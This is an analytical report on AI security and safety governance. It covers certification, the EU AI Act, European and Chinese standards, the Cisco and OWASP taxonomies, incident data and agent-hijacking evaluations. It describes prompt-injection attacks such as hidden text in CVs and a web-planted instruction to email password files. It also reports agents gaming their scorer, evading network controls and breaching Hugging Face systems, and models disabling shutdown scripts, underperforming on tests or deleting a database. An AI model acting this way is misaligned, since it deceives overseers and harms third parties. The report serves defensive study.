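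A certificate doesn't show that any product can withstand an attack. The auditor examines how the organisation makes and reviews its decisions, and does not try to trick the model. A company could record the risk that hidden text in CVs will trick its model, assign that risk to a manager, accept it at a quarterly meeting and keep its certificate while applicants continued to exploit the flaw. The certificate may also cover only one department. A buyer should read its stated scope, then ask for the results of attack tests on the product itself.

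The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management duties. prEN 18282 lists an AI management system only in an annex of recommended organisational controls, which suggests that its drafters think such a system should support technical measures, not replace them.

### ENISA, the BSI and ANSSI

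European cybersecurity agencies have published frameworks that companies can use while they wait for the standards. ENISA reviewed the field in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023) and three months later published a framework with three layers. The first covers ordinary security for the computers and networks an AI system runs on, the second covers threats specific to AI, and the third covers the needs of a particular sector. For an AI system that reads hospital scans, the first layer would include patching the servers, the second testing the model with altered images, and the third making sure doctors can keep working if the system fails.

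The layers are a sensible way to divide work between teams, and they correct the draft standard's narrow focus by starting with conventional security, but they don't specify how much testing is enough. Since then, the Cyber Resilience Act has given ENISA the more operational job of running the reporting platform. The reports submitted there could eventually provide better evidence of which attacks occur than any of ENISA's guidance.

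In 2021, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, wrote AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services. Auditors can check a service against these criteria, which cover areas such as robustness against attack, data quality and reliability. An AIC4 audit therefore examines the product more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but the BSI wrote the catalogue before LLM applications became common. Its French counterpart, ANSSI, published 35 recommendations on generative AI in 2024. In one that is especially relevant to LLM agents, ANSSI advises organisations not to let generative AI systems carry out critical actions on their computer systems automatically.

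### Can anyone assess "appropriate" security?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attack, with measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Critics can object that this standard has no content when no robust defence exists, and the same objection applies to the UK Code's duty to withstand attacks. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models offered as services, confirms that nothing in current models enforces the boundary between a developer's instructions and text from untrusted sources.

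The usual reply is that the law never demanded perfection. The AI Act's recital on cybersecurity, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for protection appropriate to the risks, taking into account the underlying computer infrastructure. EU data protection law has long required "appropriate" security too, and regulators have been able to fine companies under it. CEN and CENELEC also acknowledge in their draft that providers cannot eliminate every risk.

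This reply works well when a company can limit the harm from outside the model. An assessor can confirm that the kettle shop's refund tool caps each payment, and judge the arrangement appropriate without knowing how often attackers manage to trick the model. The CV program is a much harder case because a manipulated ranking can itself push an honest applicant off the shortlist, and no cap can prevent that. Staff can review the list, but they bought the program so that they would not have to read every CV.

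For such a system, the assessor needs to know how often attacks succeed and what rate is acceptable. As an invented example, suppose hidden instructions work 2% of the time and 20 applicants for a job try them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. An employer might be very happy with a 2% failure rate but reject a one-in-three chance of a corrupted shortlist, although both figures describe the same program. Article 15 sets no threshold. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity among them.

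*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and aims to inform the standards and benchmarks. The draft standard partly addresses these shortcomings. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and they include clauses on red-team tests and on what the tester assumes the attacker knows. But the acceptance criteria take up less than a page, and a provider may replace any technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with an alternative that it justifies in its documentation. The evidence for such justifications is often limited. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on working commercial services less than half as often as they had tested attacks.

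Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment body, so the company that sells the CV program decides whether the program's security is appropriate, though an authority may check later. This makes the missing threshold more serious, because the seller has an incentive to find its own 2% acceptable.

The critics are therefore right that nobody can yet certify that an LLM will resist hidden instructions. But they are wrong about the system as a whole, because an assessor can check whether the provider tested for such instructions, how often attacks succeeded and for which attacker, and what limits the damage when one works. The AI Act also requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may not be for a program that relies only on an LLM and a hurried recruiter to rank people, in which case the provider should keep it off the market.

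## Where is the line between security and safety?

AI security usually means protecting a system against an adversary, while AI safety means preventing harm whatever its cause. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, limit safety to unintended harm, so that the two fields do not overlap. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes to detect errors. But an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and compute a matching checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob have to compute the number with a secret key that only they know.

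Many people use "safety" more broadly. Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem. A document with "AI safety" in its title may therefore cover only accidents, or both accidents and attacks.

### Three cases that strain the distinction

When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to make it write ransomware, the adversary is a customer, the victims are third parties, and nobody has stolen or damaged anything of the developer's. Lin and colleagues call this a security failure because the user acted deliberately. Yet they define security as preserving the AI system's own confidentiality, integrity and availability, which a jailbreak may leave intact. The same problem arises in deciding whether jailbreaks should get CVE numbers.

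In the second case, a model invents facts. The kettle shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a kettle when the real limit is 30. Nobody attacked the assistant, so this is a safety failure. But if the assistant keeps inventing the same web address for returns, a thief can register it and wait for customers.

In the third case, an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker present. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026. Agents running with reduced safeguards were trying to influence the program that scored them on a test. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same event was a security incident for Hugging Face, whose defenders needed the same tools as against a human intruder,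 and a safety incident for OpenAI, which had failed to control its own agents.

### Where the frameworks put these cases

Cisco's framework, by Chang and colleagues, covers both security and safety in one scheme. So does TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

| Framework | Jailbreak for harmful help | Invented facts | Agent exceeds instructions |
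|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Misuse, one of the attacker's goals | Left out | Left out |
| OWASP's lists | Prompt Injection | Misinformation | Excessive Agency, or Rogue Agents in the agentic list |
| Cisco, version 1 | Jailbreak, an attacker's objective | Hallucinations / Misinformation, a type of harmful content | No objective of its own |
| Cisco, version 2 | Goal Hijacking | No change announced | Agentic Autonomy Failures |
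| TC260, version 3.0 | Injection attacks, a model risk | Hallucination, a model risk | Behaviour that departs from expectations, a model risk |

NIST's taxonomy covers only cases that involve an attacker, which keeps it consistent but excludes two of the three cases. OWASP focuses more on what goes wrong in applications than on who caused it. TC260 takes the broadest view and includes all three cases in one short list of risks from models.

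### Cisco's two halves

The first version of Cisco's framework, from December 2025, has one taxonomy of attacks and another of harmful content. The attack taxonomy has 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, numbered by their place in the hierarchy. Under objective OB-003, impersonation, technique AITech-3.1 covers false identities in general, and AISubtech-3.1.2 covers posing as a trusted agent or service. Chang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with higher priority, so that agents send their queries to the attacker. They leave out procedures, the exact commands and tools, because these change too quickly. Two further lists cover 14 threats to MCP and 22 to the supply chain, and refer back to the main taxonomy.

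The other half sorts harmful content into 25 categories. Sixteen belong to a group called "Safety Harms and Toxicity", which ranges from profanity to chemical weapons. The remaining nine cover hacking (2), damage to trust (4), intellectual property (2) and privacy (1). The group on trust includes invented facts and unauthorised medical advice.

The framework combines its lists of attack techniques and harmful content mainly in testing. Chang and colleagues recommend checking whether different jailbreaks can produce each kind of harmful content. Pairing every technique with every category would take 1,000 tests, so a team has to choose which pairs to test. The framework is "integrated" in that one publisher maintains both lists and explains how to combine them. An analyst still has to decide whether to record an incident as an attack, harmful content or both.

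Version 2 followed nine months later. Cisco merged jailbreaks into Goal Hijacking, which already covered prompt injection, because researchers often disagreed about which of the two labels fit an attack, and inconsistent labels make detectors less reliable. Cisco also added Agentic Autonomy Failures, an objective with three techniques that involve no attacker.

- Excessive Agency: the agent acts beyond its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
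- Goal Drift: the agent replaces its assigned goal or gradually drops its own constraints.
- Reward Hacking: the agent games the measure of its success. A shop assistant told to reduce the number of open complaints might close them unanswered.

Cisco files the Replit agent's deletion of a database under Excessive Agency. The OpenAI incident counts as both Reward Hacking and Excessive Agency.

A case counts as drift if no one can identify an outside instruction. If a user, a tool result or a poisoned document supplied the new direction, the case belongs under Goal Hijacking. Sorting failures by source always depends on the records, so a company with poor logs will count some hijackings as autonomy failures.

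Cisco has also written long specifications, which it calls constitutions, to settle borderline cases. If the shop's assistant paid an unauthorised £400 refund and then fully reversed it, an analyst could clear the harm label, but the breach of authority would stay in the audit record.

Citations of this framework's codes need to include the version, because AITech-2.1 meant a jailbreak in version 1 and means Excessive Agency in version 2.

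### One Chinese word for both

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, sets requirements for generative AI services. Its official English title uses "security requirements", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the word as "safety" in most places because the standard is mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems. A foreign company that relied on the official title might give the document to its network security staff, even though most of the tests concern a chatbot's answers about politics, ethnicity or other people's rights.

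TC260 wrote the broader AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260 has issued a version every September since 2024.

| Version | Classes of risk | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent; application | |
| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent; application; derivative | Open models, effects on jobs, knowledge of weapons, and a scheme for grading risks |
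| 3.0 (2026) | The same three | Agents, and AI with a physical body, such as robots |

Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks from how people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. None of these classes depends on intent. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 in each of its two classes. Its entry on training data covers both false content and deliberate poisoning. In Version 3.0, the entry on agents' reasoning and planning likewise covers an agent that goes off course because of its design, a change in its surroundings or hostile interference.

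*Anquan* also extends to national security. The first version's entry on supply chains is about other countries' export controls on chips and software, whereas OWASP's is about tampered components. Another entry lists the use of AI in "cognitive warfare" as a risk.

Each version matches its risks with technical countermeasures, then adds measures for governments and companies. Some countermeasures are specific. The first version tells developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, and providers to remove features that users might abuse, which for the kettle shop would mean limiting the refund tool. But six risks from models and algorithms, including theft, invented facts and adversarial attacks, get only two countermeasures in that part of the document, which are to make AI more explainable and to follow secure development standards.

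Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the second version added "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They were less impressed by its plan to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from open models into the products built on them. The grading scheme rates a risk by the system's level of intelligence, the nature of its use and its scale. A model that answers customers' questions in one shop would presumably rank below the same model in a national hospital network.

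TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version is more direct about loss of control. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also has an appendix on managing risks from agents.

The framework is voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. Their prediction gained some support in July 2026, when China's standards authority approved a plan for a mandatory national standard on agent security, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the Chinese research centre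 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

### What the generative AI standard measures

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024 with the main thresholds already in it. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Its appendix lists 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system |
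| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Using someone's likeness without permission |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content |

A provider must sample each data source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers the first 29 risks. The provider must then repeat the check on the data it has collected and filter everything that passes.

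To test the finished model, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can distribute the rest as it likes. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The second includes questions on China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

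Suppose a company assesses a new chatbot and gets the following results (all the counts are invented).

| Check | Sample | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website, before collection | 2,000 pages | 90 unlawful (4.5%) | At most 5% | The company may collect it |
| The same website, after collection | 2,000 pages | 110 unlawful (5.5%) | At most 5% | The company may not train on it |
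| Filtered data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 3,860 acceptable (96.5%) | At least 96% | Pass |
| Filtered data, checked by software | 1 million of 10 million items | 985,000 acceptable (98.5%) | At least 98% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 920 acceptable (92%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 940 acceptable (94%) | At least 90% | Pass |
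| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | 282 refused (94%) | At least 95% | Fail |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | 12 refused (4%) | At most 5% | Pass |

The chatbot fails on output safety because it is three refusals short of one threshold and has to meet them all. After the company retrains it to be more cautious, it refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions (97%), but also 21 of the 300 legitimate ones (7%), so it fails the test on legitimate questions instead.

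The thresholds apply to total scores, so a model could pass while failing every question on one risk, such as promoting terrorism. If it failed all 50 questions on that risk and answered everything else acceptably, about 25 of the failures would appear in a random sample of 1,000, and it would score about 97.5%. It would usually pass the refusal test as well. If it answered all 20 questions on that subject that it should refuse, about 12 would appear in the sample of 300, and the standard allows 15. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this.

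The standard also contains security requirements in the narrower sense. Providers have to look for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection attacks and separate the training environment from the running service. But assessors check the monitoring by reading documents and logs, and the standard sets no minimum share of attacks that the service has to withstand. These requirements are therefore as hard to fail as the European standards that require "appropriate" protection.

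GB/T 45654-2025 is formally only a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates, but the filing process gives it force. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China aims the standard mainly at these services and lists filing among its uses, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get its chatbot on the market. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

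### Should the two fields stay apart?

Lin and colleagues argue for separation because accidents and attacks need different methods, as with the checksum and the secret key. The Chinese refusal test supports their argument. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions will rarely give harmful help to a careless user who asks once, but an attacker who rewords the question 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that training models to behave well reduces accidental harm but leaves clear gaps against deliberate attacks.

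Separating security from safety also makes it easier to decide who is responsible. Lin and colleagues make this point about funding and regulation, but it also applies within a company. The kettle shop's security engineer can test for prompt injection, but the person who wrote the returns policy is better placed to catch an invented one. The Chinese standard shows another problem with using a single category. When "security" covers both censorship and protection against backdoors, a service can fail an assessment because of its political content, and an outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether it failed for that reason or because of a backdoor.

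Chang and colleagues argue for joining security and safety because attackers already combine them. One prompt injection can both get past a content filter and extract private data, and a team that watches for only one of these will miss the other. Lin and colleagues accept that the fields depend on each other, since an emergency shutdown is a safety device but is useless if an intruder can disable it. They want companies to manage both kinds of risk together while keeping the terms distinct. Qi and colleagues also want risk management to include both. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest, and is mostly about whether one taxonomy should cover both kinds of risk.

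Shared defences are the best reason for joint work on security and safety. Like the cap on refunds, a sandbox helps both, since it contains a hijacked agent as well as one that drifted. But not every measure does. Lin and colleagues warn that explaining how a model works helps the people who debug it but can reveal its weaknesses to attackers.

There are strong reasons to test security and safety separately, because a pass mark means little unless the tester says whether anyone was trying to make the system fail. Separate incident teams are harder to justify, because staff have to revoke a misbehaving agent's access before they know whether anyone attacked it.

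## Do the taxonomies match the attacks that occur?

The taxonomies name most kinds of attack that people have recorded, but they are a poor guide to which kinds are common. Many of their classes came from laboratory papers. Researchers showed that backdoor patches and membership inference worked, and NIST included them in its index whether or not a criminal had ever used them. Unlike NIST's index, ATLAS's maturity levels separate attacks shown to work in research from those used in real incidents. Incident records could in principle show how common each kind of attack is, but nobody knows what share of attacks is recorded.

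### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Practitioners doubted attacks demonstrated in the laboratory well before most companies had an LLM application. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found most of them unprepared to detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. Poisoning worried them most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, then asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced, rather than attacks they feared.

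About 17% of respondents said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three described evasion and two described poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted they were deliberate. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. NIST's definition of poisoning covers this case, although it involved no mathematics.

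In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined a security company's phishing detector, which had been uncertain about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used tricks known for decades. The researchers published screenshots of 100 such pages.

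This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. An attacker who computed gradients on a private copy of a model would leave no sign of it in the finished page. The researchers answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on intrusion detection, repeated the point in May 2026, citing the earlier work and adding no new cases.

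A larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), examined the conditions that research papers assume by asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could see, change or query.

| Common assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows the model and can submit inputs (white-box evasion) | 4.1% gave outsiders both kinds of access |
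| The attacker can submit inputs without seeing the model (black-box evasion) | 34.6% allowed this |
| A black-box attack needs 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% allowed that many; about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit |
| The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | At most about 11% took that much of their data from public sources |
| The victim adapts a model that someone else trained | 48.1% did this |

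All six attacks studied were possible against some of the systems, so the classes were sound, but many experiments gave the attacker more access than most companies do. Access is much less of an obstacle for prompt injection, because the attacker only needs to write a sentence and put it where a model will read it.

### What the incident studies found

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025, into nine classes. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for seven (5%). The other six classes, including poisoning, privacy and adversarial inputs, accounted for the remaining nine.

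The study shows little more than that its main result is plausible. Huwyler is the sole author and reports no check by a second coder. The methods section gives a different period, 2019 to 2025, and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures, which contradicts the results. "Misuse" also covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, deepfakes and staff using unapproved AI tools, so the 61% doesn't show how many cases were attacks on an AI application. Every case fitted a class, which Huwyler offers as validation, but the classes are broad enough to fit almost any case.

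The study behind OWASP's incident weighting is much larger, and Lambros and Wilson (2026) are more open about its faults. Their *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared the experts' ranking of 20 candidate risks with a ranking derived from 6,639 records. Agreement was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so chance alone could explain the agreement. The table shows the five largest disagreements.

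| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of LLMs as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

The intervals are so wide that prompt injection could rank anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. The expert survey is also limited evidence, since only about 29 people answered it. The two agent risks may rank low because they are new. Misinformation's high rank depends on the news-based part of the collection, which has only 342 records, and nobody had measured the classifiers' accuracy on those records.

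*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories, which are notices of software flaws, about LLM packages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data. No weakness specific to LLMs stood out. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database for threats missing from ATLAS, and several of the cases it listed were also conventional attacks.

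The source largely determines the answer. Journalists write about deepfakes and false answers, while software maintainers publish advisories about code they can repair.

### Traps on the open web

Google looked for attacks that had been planted on web pages but had not yet reached a victim. Its researchers used an archive that collects 2–3 billion web pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that they searched for known injection phrases, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google found a great many false alarms because research papers, blog posts and security articles quote the same phrases.

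The real injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks and harmless guidance. Some were malicious, including an instruction to email a computer's password file and the contents of a folder that normally holds login keys. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as seeing no "significant amounts of advanced attacks", even though others had published working data-theft prompts in 2025.

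This fits the older finding that attackers start with whatever is easy. But Google searched for known phrases, which misses new wording, and left out social media. The web archive it searched also contains no private email, which is how EchoLeak would have arrived. The scan could not show how many agents followed the planted prompts it found.

### How the record misleads

The most obvious distortion comes from what is disclosed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect much fuller data about their own systems than the news-based databases contain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that news favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Legal reporting duties may not fill the gap for researchers, because the EU AI Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the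 serious-incident reports they receive.

Databases also differ in what they count as an AI incident. More than a third of Lambros and Wilson's records described something outside their taxonomy, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found database entries that would not count as AI incidents under some definitions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raised a similar objection to the ATLAS case studies that are researchers' demonstrations.

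Even a valid entry may represent more than one event. Mengesha and colleagues looked for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some entries covered many users.

Duplicate entries inflate the count of famous cases. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to incidents already on file. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* can merge entries with similar titles from within a year of each other, but this could count two attacks on one product as a single incident.

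Someone also has to choose a class for each record. In Lambros and Wilson's study, a human reviewer labelled 1,200 records before seeing the labels chosen by three language models, and disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time. The reviewer's final decision overruled the models on 553 records. When the models put a record under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, they were right only about 13% of the time, compared with 93% for Prompt Injection. Some cases have no single right answer. A political deepfake, for example, is misinformation, a weapon and possibly a way past a filter. The overall order of the classes was more stable than the individual labels, but Lambros and Wilson checked it against answers from the same single reviewer.

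Successful defences also keep attacks out of the record, which OWASP calls the "defense effect". The invented figures below show how this effect and unequal reporting can reverse a ranking.

| Event | Attempts | Stopped | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Data theft by an intruder | 800 | 50% | 400 | 10% | 40 |
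| False answer, with no attacker | – | – | 200 | 50% | 100 |

Prompt injection does the most harm in this example but is reported least. Dividing each attack type's count by its reporting rate would rank them correctly, but analysts have to guess the rates. An analyst who guessed 10% for prompt injection instead of 2% would estimate 200 harmful events and rank it equal to false answers.

If reporting habits stay the same, trends over time are easier to interpret than rankings, but they have to account for changes in use. If the number of agents triples while incidents double, incidents per agent fall by a third. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately, and do not classify a risk when the evidence for either is too weak.

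### The agent-hijacking test

Incident counts can't show how well a particular agent would resist attack, so developers also test agents directly, often with collections of known attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much such a test can miss.

The team tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, such as dealing with a user's email, and encountered a hidden instruction to do something harmful. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best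 new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which they had not been designed for.

NIST would classify both the old and new attacks as indirect prompt injection, so a test plan with one checkbox for that class would have had it ticked after the 11% result. The taxonomy identified the threat correctly, but testing for a class of attack is weak evidence that a system resists the attacks within it.

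CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 attempts on each task would almost certainly have succeeded. The attacks must have nearly always failed on some tasks and succeeded easily on others. The average doesn't show this variation, and it also gives a harmless email the same weight as a malicious program.

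A list of known attacks is still worth running after every change because it takes little effort and a failure reveals a real problem, but a pass is much less informative. The kettle shop would learn more by having a tester spend a few days writing emails aimed at its own refund assistant, try the best ones repeatedly on new orders, and record how much money each one moved.

### Newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of more recent models, a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini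 2.5 Pro.

These rates do not show that vulnerability fell from 81% to below 10%, because the contest counted every rough attempt, whereas the 81% was for the best finished attack, and the contest also required concealment. The rates also do not estimate how often companies are attacked. Contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks with a single injection. Successes kept pace with attempts throughout the contest, which suggests that contestants were not running out of ideas.

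CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A test plan built from attacks on old or weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

Organisers have responded by repeating the contest with new models. It had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection's model was also taking part in a three-week contest against the agent software that companies deploy, which is closer to a real attack than a simulated inbox is. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise treats the problem as one that a company has to keep working on.

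## Who uses the frameworks, and can they be combined?

Many people read the frameworks, but there is little good evidence on how many organisations apply them. OWASP announced in September 2026 that its new LLM list had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in 48 hours, and that the project had over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show interest, but people can download the list without acting on it, for example by removing an agent's unnecessary permissions.

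The surveys don't establish how many organisations use OWASP's list or ATLAS. Netskope (2026) reports that more than a third of organisations had separate teams adopting AI tools with no shared framework, standards or security policies. It also reports that 39% had a near-miss in which data was unintentionally exposed, and that 17% of those changed nothing afterwards. But a company with only its own internal rules would count as having a shared framework. Netskope also sells security for cloud and AI services, so it stands to gain if readers worry about ungoverned AI.

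In Gartner's informal poll *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, 169 participants picked the entries on OWASP's list that most concerned them. Insecure output handling got 40% and prompt injection only 13%, although prompt injection has topped every edition of the list. Another poll on the same page was about frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide to managing AI risks, got 50%, MAESTRO got 20%, and ATLAS, Google's SAIF and an OWASP guide got 10% each. These shares are all multiples of ten, so the poll could have had as few as ten voters.

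The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated ATLAS "Assess" in April, which means it is worth exploring but ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks had found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

### What auditors accept

Audit rules are better evidence of use, because an organisation has to show an assessor what it did. In *Information Security Manual June 2024 Changes* (2024), Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, added a control (ISM-1923) recommending that developers of LLM applications mitigate OWASP's Top 10. The agency's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) rescinded that control and added 11 specific ones for AI. The new controls include verifying the source of models, limiting the rate of queries, and hiding a model's exact confidence scores, which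 can help an attacker work out how to fool it.

An assessor can test a rate limit far more easily than a general instruction to mitigate ten risks. The new controls still reflect OWASP's influence, with headings such as "Unbounded consumption" and "Excessive agency". However, none of the 11 controls mentions prompt injection.

*ISM June 2026 changes* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Cybernion, says that the agency added four more AI controls in June and that assessors will test them on systems that hold sensitive government data and have AI features. Cybernion calls this the first time the manual has treated AI applications as their own attack surface, but that claim overlooks the 11 AI controls from December.

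India's incident-response agency, CERT-In, was stricter in its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025). According to Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean*, auditors should not treat short lists such as the OWASP Top 10 as standards, because they give only a partial view of security gaps. But the rules, which also cover audits of AI systems, accept OWASP's much longer verification standard for applications as a reference, according to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*. CERT-In therefore objects to using a top ten as an audit standard, which OWASP's volunteers did not design it to be.

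Buyers who write security terms into a contract face the same choice between citing a list and naming controls that they can test.

A citation in an official document may also mean little. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists ATLAS, OWASP and NIST's taxonomy among its references, but this creates no duty to follow them. The guide links to the taxonomy's first finished edition, which NIST has since replaced.

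### Testing tools and insurers

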